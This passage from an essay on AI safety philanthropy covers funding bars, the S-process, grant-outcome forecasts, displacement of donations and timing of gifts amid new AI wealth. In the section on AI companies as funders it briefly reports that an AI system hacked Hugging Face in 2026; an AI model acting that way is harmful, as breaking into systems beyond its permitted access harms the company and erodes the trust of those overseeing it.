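| $100,000 | above 2.9 | Four months of a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000); a year for a highly recommended computer scientist to look for new ways that models fail ($55,000) |
| $1M | above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a doctorate to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000); four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
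| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year in a new research area for someone whose earlier training grant had brought no substantial results ($85,000); a project management workshop ($10,000) |
| $10M | below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); a conference trip to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important ($2,000) |

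The table starts with a person whom a leading team already needs, followed by newcomers with a sensible plan and a good mentor, then people whose last grant achieved little, and then work the managers doubted. The fund had about $1M in reserves and promises at the time, so the senior contractor would have got the $40,000 anyway, and a new donor's money would have gone to the better projects in the $5M row.

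The scores rank the grants but don't measure how much good each one does, so you can't tell from them how much less a grant at 2.5 achieves than one at 2.9. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would reach the bar, and scored it carefully only if it came close. This helps a donor deciding where to give next, because the next dollar would pay for grants near the bar, but it makes the ranking of the other grants less reliable. A reader also pointed out that picking applications at random gives small grants too much prominence. The fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, and most of a donor's money goes to the larger ones.

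The bar depends on who applies as well as on how much money there is. Before November 2022 the fund had a bar of 2.0 and never spent as much as $7.5M in six months. By mid-2023 it was receiving more and better applications, and funding every application above the same bar would have used the full $7.5M, so its room for more funding had grown although nothing about the fund had changed. A list like this one can go out of date within months.

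The Long-Term Future Fund updated its list twice. In November 2023, when it had a clearer idea of its income, it described ten applications it had just turned down. One person wanted $25,000 to continue studying a language model that plays chess. Another, a British think-tank fellow, wanted $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, to qualify for policy jobs in the American government. A later post covered nine applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, costing $566,000 in total. They included $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on the international governance of AI, $6,000 for someone with a job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, and $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on how predictable AI systems are. The fund wrote that further donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

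One reader complained that the post did not reveal which of the nine had succeeded. This hardly matters to a donor, because all nine are so close to the bar that any of them fairly represents the next grant. They look stronger than the typical borderline applicant Zhang described in 2023, who was a student or recent graduate of a leading university with some interest in the field and a proposal that the managers didn't find compelling. Most of the people in the later list have published research or run a programme. The bar may have risen, or better people may have applied. The fund was also asking for money when it wrote these descriptions, so it had a strong incentive to make them attractive.

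None of these lists describes a gift made today, because the managers are closing the fund and spending what remains. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026), Parikh explains that they did not hand the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and their successors have yet to earn their own reputation. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor fund's staff write that they could use several times their starting money, typically in grants below $150,000, but they don't break this down by budget. They have promised quarterly reports with sample grants, the first before the end of 2026. Until then, a donor could reasonably ask the staff for a table like the one from 2023.

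### Comparing the next step at many applicants

The 2023 table covers one fund's applicants and relies on scores that don't measure value. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, short for "simulation process", instead starts with curves estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, declare conflicts of interest and read applications before drawing a curve for each applicant. In an early version of the software, three settings determined each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the curve bends between those two points.

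According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give out money. On each turn, it gives a small sum on one recommender's behalf to the applicant whose next dollar is most valuable on that recommender's curves. The recommenders look at the results, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funder's own curves determine how much money each recommender directs, and the funder can adjust the final grants.

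A simple example shows how a recommender can use the curves to decide grants. Suppose the recommender values the first dollar at 10 for applicant P and 6 for applicant Q, and each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 that applicant receives.

| Money given out | P receives | Q receives | Value of the next dollar at P | Value of the next dollar at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 | 6 |
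| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 | 6 |
| $600,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| $800,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 4 |

With a budget of $600,000, the recommender gives P five times as much as Q, but would split the next $200,000 equally between them. A donor who sees only the grants would conclude that P is the better choice, while the recommender would be indifferent between the two.

Suppose instead that two recommenders each allocate half of the $600,000. The first holds the views above. The second thinks that P is worthless and that Q's first dollar is worth 8, with the value of later dollars falling at the same rate. The first recommender gives all $300,000 to P, whose next dollar is still worth 7, more than Q's first. The second gives everything to Q. So P receives $300,000 although half the panel would give it nothing. The fund intends this, and writes in its announcements that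 the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

Real recommenders differ widely on how much to give the same organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2025 recommenders into a main group and two smaller ones, one interested in freedom and the other in fairness. The main and freedom groups had nearly equal sums to give. The main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, and the freedom group recommended $1.0M. For SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA, the main group recommended $1.4M and the freedom group $77,000. They sometimes came close to agreeing, as when one recommended $477,000 for Palisade Research and the other $441,000. But for roughly 40 of the nearly 90 successful applications, one of the two groups recommended some money and the other none.

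The year before was similar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the main group recommended $1.05M for the Center for AI Safety, the freedom group $19,000 and the fairness group nothing. The main group had 3.6 times as much money as the freedom group, which explains only a small part of the 55-fold difference between their recommendations. The fund also recommended a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, even though two recommenders publicly distanced themselves from it.

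But these figures exaggerate the disagreement. In the example, the first recommender gives Q nothing but still values its first dollar at 6. A zero in the fund's tables can also mean that a recommender had something better to fund, or that someone else had already given enough. To see the panel's overall view, a donor can look at the "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. In 2025 its allocation to FAR AI, a research organisation, was $676,000, while no group of real recommenders gave FAR AI more than $170,000, which suggests that many recommenders thought it was good but few thought it was the best option.

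The method also rewards applicants for naming more uses for money, even weak ones. Suppose an applicant stops receiving money once its next dollar is worth half as much as its first. If a recommender draws the value of each further dollar as a straight line that falls to zero at $200,000, the applicant gets $100,000. If the applicant can name even a weak use for $400,000, the line reaches zero there instead and the applicant gets $200,000, although its best plans haven't changed. A curve that only falls also can't describe a project that would achieve nothing with half the money it needs.

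The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded is therefore its most useful publication for a donor, provided the donor checks what each organisation has raised since. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) opens the same method to other funders. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the rest. Habryka suggests that funders allow about ten hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about fifty to judge the applications themselves.

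### Forecasting an outcome with and without the gift

A recommender's curve contains a judgement about what counts as good, which nobody can check afterwards. FutureSearch tried to replace part of that judgement with a forecast of something observable. For each of its 18 proposals, it asked whether a named outside body would, by the end of 2028, take a publicly documented action that involved a sacrifice and relied on the project's work after 1 August 2026. It adapted the question to each project, and for ControlAI the action is a member of parliament signing a campaign statement.

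Its AI forecaster estimated the chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of the remaining sum, or all of it. FutureSearch points out that a simple forecast for "fully funded" projects would mislead, because the fact that someone funded a project is evidence that it is good. The forecaster therefore had to estimate what the donor's own decision would change. In the $0 case, the project may still get money from other funders. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total and used an average of 78 searches per proposal.

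| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No gift | Part of the sum | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers from other G7 countries than the US, or from the European Parliament, sign its statements | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1M) |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96M) |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47M) |
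| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects | 16% | 20% ($20,000) | 26% ($50,000) |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150,000) | 49% ($589,000) |

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) explains the figures for ControlAI. The campaign claimed more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters, but the forecaster counted only 120 to 130 in total under the question's strict rules. Reaching 250 therefore takes about four new signatures a month for 29 months. $250,000 would pay for modest growth in Canada and Germany and add 25 to 45 signatures. The full $1M would roughly double ControlAI's capacity outside the United States, though politics and the supply of good local staff would still limit it.

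The partial amounts show how fast returns fall. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 percentage points, or 6 per $100,000. The other $750,000 adds 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. In 17 of the 18 proposals, the first part of the money achieves more per dollar than the rest, and at AI Safety Camp the two parts do equally well. This is only weak evidence of how returns actually behave, because the forecaster may simply expect them to diminish. Still, it suggests that a donor who can't fill a whole funding gap needn't worry much about filling only part of it.

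The outcomes are not equally valuable, so comparing proposals also requires judging their relative worth. That is hard, but it is a narrower question than which organisation is better. On these forecasts, $50,000 adds 10 points at AI Safety Camp and about 3 points at ControlAI, if the early gains there are even. ControlAI is then the better choice only if 250 signatures are worth more than about 3.3 times as much as two adopted camp projects.

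The numbers depend heavily on how strictly the outcomes are defined. Many AI developers already use Transluce's tools privately, but they seldom name the software when they publish test results. The AI Futures Project's two best-known reports came out before August 2026, so future citations of them don't count. ControlAI would fail with 249 signatures. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't suit the question, including community spaces and efforts to raise public awareness. It did not contact the applicants, and it warns that its forecaster gives too little weight to problems that would worry a funder but hardly affect the outcome.

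To see what its method adds, FutureSearch gave three of the questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The two forecasts for Transluce nearly agreed. For ControlAI with no gift, Claude's estimate was 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because Claude accepted the campaign's own count of supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude's estimate was 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%, because Claude found that the lab's chief executive advises the European Union on enforcing its AI law, which is favourable evidence that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that $2.47M is supposed to add. Some of the error may cancel out when a donor subtracts one forecast from another, but a difference of a few points between proposals means little.

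FutureSearch reports that its forecaster beats other AI agents on thousands of other questions. Its forecasts for these proposals will not resolve until the end of 2028, and even then only in part. Each proposal will receive one sum of money, so nobody will observe what would have happened with a different sum. A donor who wants to know how much difference a gift made can therefore never check this for a single project.

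The method was most useful for Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop as they learn. Its request for money had been online since mid-2024. The forecaster found that Timaeus had since merged into Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160M grant, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. So $589,000 would raise the chance of success by only 3 percentage points. The chance without any gift is 46%, among the highest on the list, so a donor who looked only at the chance of success might have chosen Timaeus, a mistake that a few minutes of searching for recent news would have prevented.

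### A gap that depends on hiring

A specific decision can open a funding gap, as happened at Forethought, which researches how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI. Partway through a hiring round, its leader wrote that the applicants were better than expected and that Forethought might want to make more offers than it could pay for. In that case, further donations would probably mean more researchers. A donor can check this by asking how many candidates passed, how many the budget covers, and who would manage any extra hires.

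The statement also explains why the gap remained. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors, but Good Ventures had decided that Forethought did not fit its preferences. Forethought's regular donors were mostly private individuals who could not easily cover the whole sum. A gap with a reason like this is more believable than one that every informed funder has passed over without explanation. The leader also acknowledged that the organisation is young, that its research may change direction, and that it is unclear how to quantify its impact.

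In February 2026 five of the people who distribute money for Manifund gave Forethought $365,000. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 of it, had invited Forethought to apply, and another donor described it as "at least somewhat funding constrained". By the end of July Forethought was seeking $2.9M. FutureSearch estimated a 12% chance that two official policy documents would use Forethought's new research as a basis for action without this sum, and a 21% chance with it. Governments and companies rarely credit a think tank so explicitly, so the forecast probably misses much of whatever influence Forethought has.

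The expected return on donations falls faster than the quality of the candidates, because an organisation may not find enough people worth hiring. Suppose it already has the money for two new hires, and each further hire costs $250,000. It has a 50% chance of finding at least three people worth hiring and a 20% chance of finding four. If the third hire would do 40 units of good and the fourth 30, the next $250,000 does 20 units of good on average and the $250,000 after that only 6. If the hiring round fails, the money goes into reserves, where it may pay for someone next year. A donor can wait for the round to end, or promise the money on condition that a third candidate accepts.

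### Warning signs in an appeal

Many appeals consist almost entirely of past successes. These are some evidence, since grantees with good earlier work tend to do better, but they reflect what the average dollar achieved, and sometimes the people responsible have left. A donor can ask who did the work, whether they are still there, and whether the new money would pay for more of the same work or for something else.

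Another bad sign is that nobody can explain what would change with another $200,000. If the only answer is that the money would "support the mission", the organisation either hasn't planned its next step or expects the gift to replace income it would have raised anyway. An organisation can have a specific answer and still ask for unrestricted gifts. Forethought asked for fairly unrestricted support, and its next step was to hire more of the people it had just interviewed.

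An organisation's fundraising target may also rise as donations arrive. It might ask for $500,000, raise $400,000, and then announce that it needs $900,000. There can be a good reason, such as a strong group of applicants or the loss of a large grant. But organisations have an incentive to spend whatever they raise, because funders tend to give less to those with money left over, and plans can grow to fit the budget. Donors can save a dated copy of the original appeal and compare it with the later plans. Better still, they can ask before giving at what total the organisation would tell donors to send their money elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund came close to answering that in 2023, when it asked donors not to give if they thought another organisation would make better use of the next dollar.

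## How other funders' decisions change the effect of a donation

Even a careful estimate of what an organisation would do with another $100,000 can overstate what a donor achieves, because other funders may change their own grants in response. If a foundation would have given the organisation that $100,000 anyway, the organisation ends up with the same budget and the foundation can spend the money elsewhere. The donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with it.

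### The displacement formula

Displacement, written d, is the share of a donation that other funders offset by giving less to the same recipient. For each dollar donated, the organisation's budget grows by 1 − d dollars, and the other funders keep d dollars for something else. So

effect = (1 − d) × V + d × W

where V is the good that the next dollar does at the chosen organisation and W is the good that a dollar does in the funders' alternative use. If d is 0.7, V is 10 and W is 4, the effect is 3 + 2.8, or 5.8. A donor who ignored displacement would expect 10, and a donor who thought of displaced money as wasted would expect only 3.

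Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding*, gives the example of donating $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11M from Open Philanthropy. Either the centre has $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less next time and makes another grant with the money. Todd concludes that in either case the gift does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants. This assumes that V and W are equal, which is reasonable if the funder stopped at $11M because a further dollar would do no more good at the centre than elsewhere. Under that assumption, d drops out of the formula. Displacement matters when a gift goes to something much better or much worse than the funder's other options.

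The size of d depends on how the funder sets its grant.

| How the large funder sets its grant | d | Effect if V is 10 and W is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It pays whatever is missing from a fixed budget | 1 | 4 |
| It has already committed a fixed sum | 0 | 10 |
| It adds a dollar for each dollar from other donors | −1 | 16 |

The last row applies to organisations that limit any one funder to half of their income, so a dollar from another donor lets the funder give one more. The funder takes that extra dollar from something worth W, so the effect is 2V − W. If V and W are both 4, the effect is 4, the same as without the match. The zero in the second row may not last, because at the next grant round the funder may notice that the organisation has more in reserve and give less.

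Donors can rarely find out d exactly, but they may only need to know whether it is above or below some level. Suppose the alternative is a project that does 7 units of good per dollar and nobody else will fund. With the values in the table, the first gift does 10 − 6d units, so it is the better choice if d is below 0.5. The organisation can usually explain how its main funder decided the size of last year's grant, and what happened to that grant when other donations came in.

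### When every recommendation is worth the same

Donors often ask their advisers which recommendation is the most cost-effective. In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) argues that this is usually the wrong question. If his team does its job, it directs money to each opportunity until the next dollar there is worth no more than the team's funding bar, so anything well above the bar gets funded with or without a particular donor. A gift to one recommendation then frees money for the others, and its value equals the bar whichever one the donor picks.

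In the formula, d is 1 and W is the bar, so V has no effect on the result. Donors therefore shouldn't wait to give until the team is especially excited about something. The team's excitement is usually about the first or average dollar, which matters to the grantmaker who found the opportunity but not to a donor who arrives later.

The argument holds only if the team influences enough money to fund every opportunity above its bar, and that money is available in time. The team also has to know what other donors are giving and stop recommending an opportunity once that opportunity has enough money. Finally, the donor has to share the team's view of what is valuable. A donor who thinks that one recommendation is excellent and the rest are worthless should care a great deal about displacement, because in that donor's view W is close to zero.

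Stein-Perlman names several exceptions. Sometimes the law limits how much each person can give. Some donors suit a recipient better than others, or pay less tax on a particular kind of gift. And an opportunity may be so urgent, sensitive or strange that the team can't be sure of funding it. These exceptions leave some opportunities above the bar, so he advises many donors to set money aside for them.

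Readers doubted whether the stopping rule works in practice, and one pointed out that politicians never announce that they have enough money. Stein-Perlman replied that his team usually has a target and stops recommending a campaign once the campaign reaches it. Sometimes the team collects pledges first and calls in only as many as are needed. The same reader described being urged, by someone other than Stein-Perlman or his colleague, to press another donor for more at the end of a campaign's first day of fundraising. That person already knew that the day had gone very well and that further gifts were worth much less, but mentioned this only afterwards. The story shows how much a donor depends on hearing about other people's gifts in time.

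### Two campaigns with a legal limit

The clearest exceptions were the US congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, to which each person could give up to about $7,000. Bores, a New York state legislator, had championed the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote two AI safety bills, one of which, SB 53, became law. Eric Neyman, who also recommends donations of this kind, called them the two biggest legislative champions for AI safety in the country.

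A foundation can't contribute to a candidate, and a billionaire can give a candidate no more than anyone else can. So no large funder could fill the gap, and d was low. V also stayed high, because both campaigns ran short of willing donors while they could still use more money. Late in 2025 Neyman estimated that a gift to Bores did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity, and that its value would fall by almost half after December.

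Stein-Perlman's bars allow a rough comparison with political donations that have no such limit. His team would pay about $700 million in political donations, or $3 billion in donations to charities, for what it calls a 1% improvement in the future. A marginal political dollar is therefore worth about 4.3 charity dollars to the team. He adds that roughly the first $50,000 a donor gives to politics each year is worth substantially more, because it can go to candidates. The difference between 4.3 and Neyman's 25 probably overstates the effect of the legal limit, since the team's bar for charities may be higher than the standard charity in Neyman's comparison. Both figures depend on the advisers' own judgement of how much a friendly legislator changes the future.

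The limits can also make displacement useful. If a rich donor pays for an uncapped project that small donors would otherwise have supported, the small donors can give to candidates instead, and W is then larger than V. With V at 4, W at 10 and d at 0.7, the rich donor's dollar does 8.2 units of good, just over twice what it does at the project itself.

Limits on gifts to candidates don't apply to super PACs, which can spend any amount as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation, named Alex Bores its main target in November 2025. By April it had spent about $2.5M on advertisements attacking him (Neyman 2026, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*). About 360 people would each have to give the legal maximum to Bores's campaign to match that sum.

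Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. Lasher had 39% and Bores 35% with most votes counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026), and the gap was still about four points when nearly all the scanners had reported (City & State, 2026). Wiener won in November, defeating Connie Chan, whom the retiring Nancy Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

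One loss and one win are little evidence of whether the gifts were good bets, because their value lay in the chance of changing the result. Apart from any attention they drew to AI, the donations to Bores had no effect in Congress, and those to Wiener had an effect only if Wiener would otherwise have lost. Bores's four-point defeat at least suggests that the New York race was close enough for money to matter.

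### Money that the funder may not spend in time

So far W has been the value of a grant that the large funder makes instead. But the funder may keep the money for years. Suppose it has $10 billion and plans to spend $1 billion a year for ten years. Small donors then give $1 billion in the first year to projects it would have funded. To keep total spending even, the funder spends only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the next nine. The field's spending rises by $100 million a year instead of by $1 billion at once. If advanced AI arrives after three years and money can do no good after that, the small donors' $1 billion will have added only $300 million to the field's spending while it could still do good.

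A toy model of giving to global health expresses this as a discount. In the model, a large funder always covers whatever the best programmes still need, so a dollar donated to them leaves the funder with one more dollar for later. The funder spends a fixed fraction f of its original capital each year. If advanced AI arrives after t years and makes further giving useless, the funder has spent a share f × t of its capital by then, up to a maximum of 1, and the donation keeps that share of its apparent value. At 5% a year, the donation keeps half its apparent value if AI arrives in ten years and a quarter if AI arrives in five.

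Nobody knows f or t, so the model averages over a range of values for both. Under forecasts of a 25% chance of advanced AI by 2029 and 50% by 2039, a gift to a programme above Open Philanthropy's bar for global health kept about 55% of its apparent value. Under forecasts of a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030, it kept about 35%.

The discount applies only to programmes that the funder would otherwise pay for. GiveWell's recommendations were then worth 7 to 8 times as much per dollar as cash given to very poor people. At 55% of that value, a gift to them is worth about 4 times cash. A programme worth 5 or 6 times cash falls below the funder's bar, so a small donor who supports it displaces nobody and does more good. In effect, the donor is spending faster on the funder's behalf.

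The model's author thought the real effect was probably smaller. The funder in the model never speeds up its spending, but a real one might if AI began to transform the economy over several years. Allowing for this raised the result by about 5 percentage points. Coefficient Giving's spending on global health did speed up in 2026, so 55% may now be too low for anyone who still accepts those forecasts. Someone who expects advanced AI sooner would adjust in the other direction.

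For AI safety, the formula needs one more number, the probability q that the funder spends a saved dollar while it can still help:

effect = (1 − d) × V + d × q × W

With d at 0.7, V at 10 and W at 4, the effect is 5.5 if q is 0.9 and 4.4 if q is 0.5. A high q seems more likely in AI safety than in global health. The largest funder is increasing its AI safety grants quickly, but it is short of staff time, so a saved dollar may go unspent until someone can place it. Delay also does more harm in AI safety. A bednet bought next year protects a child about as well as one bought today, but a research result that arrives shortly before the system it concerns leaves others little time to build on it. The delay therefore lowers W even if the funder does spend the money in time.

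### What an outside donor can add

A donor can avoid most displacement by funding work that the largest funder will not support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, January 2025) listed work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can be sentient, the rationality community around the LessWrong forum, and outreach to high school students. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to look dependent on American money, and political campaigns could not accept foundation money.

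Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher there. If so, the best unfunded project there did 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as the weakest funded project elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's range of 2 to 5 times supports the same conclusion, though Todd's figures, like that range, are rough judgements.

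Such lists go out of date quickly. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider, case by case, grants on possible AI sentience and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. It is also unclear how large the conservative gap ever was. One grantmaker who had looked for conservative projects for years reported that millions of dollars were available for them, but that too few were good enough to fund. Critics answered that founders had stayed away because they expected no support. Both accounts could be true. The first implies that an existing conservative group has little need of another donor, and the second that a credible promise of money might lead people to start new groups.

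New donors may also notice what the largest funder misses. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognise how much more useful technical safety research had become as AI improved, and it was glad that a smaller body, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding that research. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage its grantees to find other donors.

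Independence between funders also benefits grantees. *EA Funds organisational update* explains why the parent body of the Long-Term Future Fund became more independent of Open Philanthropy, a step that Open Philanthropy staff proposed. Both sides hoped that funders would hold a wider range of views and that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single funder. They also hoped that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which is hard for anyone whose salary depends on it.

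These benefits depend on the size of the gift and on how the donor chooses. Todd thought that many organisations got 80% of their money from one donor. If such an organisation has a budget of $2M, an extra $1,000 from someone else lowers that share to 79.96%, while $500,000 lowers it to 64%. Todd had already pointed out in 2021 that a donor who copies the largest funder's choices adds no independent judgement. Small donors have a better chance of adding something when they know of a person or new project that no grantmaker has come across.

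### When other funders have already said no

A gap may also exist because informed people looked at the work and thought it was weak. Stein-Perlman's *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. If others could have funded a project, a donor's money makes a difference only when all of them declined, and they may have known something the donor doesn't.

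Suppose a donor thinks half of all projects of some kind are good, and other funders support 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. Out of 100 projects, 10 good ones and 40 weak ones remain unfunded, so an unfunded project has only a 20% chance of being good. If a good project does 10 units of good per dollar and a weak one does 1, the expected value of a dollar falls from 5.5 units to 2.8. The donor's gift displaces no other funding, but on average it does less good per dollar than the 4 units that a fully displaced dollar would have done in the earlier example.

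But the donor's estimate stays at 5.5 if the other funders declined for reasons unrelated to quality. A foundation that refuses a whole category of work, for example, leaves both good and weak projects unfunded.

Linch Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, describes applications that the Long-Term Future Fund or another central grantmaker rejected, with details changed to protect the applicants. One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common there. Another applicant had produced nothing from an earlier grant and never explained why. In a third case, a different funder reported serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the rejected projects. Several donors said they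 had given because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would approve the project and they could pay faster, but in some of these cases the fund had already rejected it.

Grantmakers can't publish most of these reasons without exposing private information or humiliating people who applied in good faith. Donors can ask grantmakers privately, and can ask applicants who else has turned them down, but few do so consistently. Chen said in 2023 that Manifund had consulted other funders on only about 2 of its first 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

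Rejections can be wrong as well. Zhang worried about several small warning signs in an applicant's history, but another funder paid for the project before he had finished checking, and his worries proved unfounded. Chen cited his own forecasting site, Manifold, which two funders turned down before a third took the risk. He thinks missing one outstanding project is worse than funding many poor ones. That holds when failed projects are merely useless, but less well when they can do harm. Funders who talk to each other constantly may also start making the same mistakes.

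A donor concerned about displacement might wait to give until everyone else has refused. Stein-Perlman considers this uncooperative. If two donors are each willing to fill a $100,000 gap but wait for the other to do it, the project starts late or not at all. Each also gains by hiding its plans, which makes d harder for everyone to estimate. He has no general rule for sharing costs, but notes that it is often clear whose area a project falls in. He finds most matching pledges deceptive, though they can be a fair way for two funders to share a project's cost.

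### When the other funder is an AI company

Companies fund safety research because it protects their reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. One writer on AI safety argued in 2026 that this commercial motive makes some donations nearly worthless. The writer reasoned that a company pays for safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more profit than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a donor then pays for research that the company would have wanted, the company stops spending sooner, and the total amount of safety work hardly changes.

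The company may also spend what it saves on building more powerful AI, in which case W is negative. If d is 0.8, V is 10 and W is −2, the effect is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Published research could add to this harm by saving money for every company that uses it, but the writer thinks the extra harm is minor because safety budgets are a small part of what companies spend.

A donation that prevents small AI failures may also reduce the safety work that others would have done. Visible failures worry companies and governments, which leads them to do more safety work, and that work then makes visible failures less common. After an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, companies had a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety, so the writer expects them to pay for more of the work that donors used to fund. On this view, research that prevents small failures could even be slightly harmful,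 because those failures serve as early warnings.

Both arguments are simplified models, and nobody has measured d for company spending. It is probably well below 1 for independent testing, which is valuable partly because the company isn't doing it. People who care about extreme risks may also do better work than a company would buy for its reputation. The argument about warnings is riskier to act on, because it assumes that early failures stay small and that governments respond sensibly. When choosing a grant, a donor can still reasonably assume a high d if a company would probably produce similar research within a few months.

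By the same reasoning, displacement is lower for work that companies have little commercial reason to do. The writer's examples are ambitious research that would help only with much more powerful systems, ways of verifying an international treaty on AI, and advocacy for binding rules.

Advocacy faces opposition instead. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that technology companies spent tens of millions of dollars on races in the 2026 midterms, and more money for AI safety advocates could provoke more lobbying against them. The writer expects the advocates to come out ahead, because the public distrusts technology companies and lobbying also has diminishing returns. Bores's defeat shows that this is far from certain. A donor can account for opposing lobbying by subtracting its effect from V before using the formula. If each dollar of advocacy provokes 50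 cents of equally effective lobbying against it, a programme that seemed to do 10 units of good per dollar does 5.

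## Whether to give now or later as AI wealth reaches charities

An estimate of how much good a dollar does applies only at a particular time. A year later, a dollar given to the same organisation with the same plans may do much more or much less good, because other funding has arrived or disappeared. AI safety has both gained and lost funding since 2022, and many donors now expect a far larger inflow.

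### Plenty, scarcity and plenty again

In early October 2022, Forbes estimated the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, at $17 billion and Dustin Moskovitz's at $8.2 billion. With about $7 billion from other people, the fortunes available to causes that effective altruists favour came to roughly $32 billion, more than half of it Bankman-Fried's. His charitable fund had already granted about $31 million to reduce risks from AI. FTX collapsed in November, wiping out his fortune.

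One forum user later recalled that people, perhaps hundreds, had left paid jobs during the boom to start AI safety organisations, though that number is a guess. A few months later, funding had fallen back to its old level, but many more people needed a share of it. The Long-Term Future Fund's record is consistent with this account. Before the crash, its bar for funding an application was a score of 2.0, and by August 2023 it could afford only applications above 2.9. The fund put some applications on hold that year. One applicant, in the discussion of its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, described emailing twice in four months without an answer.

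A donor who had held back some money in early 2022, in something other than cryptocurrency, could therefore have funded clearly better projects in 2023. Few people predicted this, and holding money back would have looked like needless delay at the time.

In 2026 funders expect abundant money, which has already led Coefficient Giving to halve its cost-effectiveness bar for global health. A funder that can move money between years should keep spending today until the last dollar does no more good than the same dollar would do later, with interest. If every funder could do this, a small donor would gain little from good timing, but most of the new AI wealth can't be moved yet.

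### What has moved and what people only intend

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Nearly all of the promised money consists of shares, so its value rises and falls with the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). This table values the Anthropic holdings at $87.64.

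| Holding | Value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Transferred to a fund that the company owns; no timetable for paying it out |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic's employees | about $21 billion | Pledged; most cannot move before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | about $49 billion | Promised under the company's donation programme |
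| 80% of the co-founders' shares | about $118 billion | Intended; the founders can change their minds |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | Owned by the foundation; valued in 2025 |

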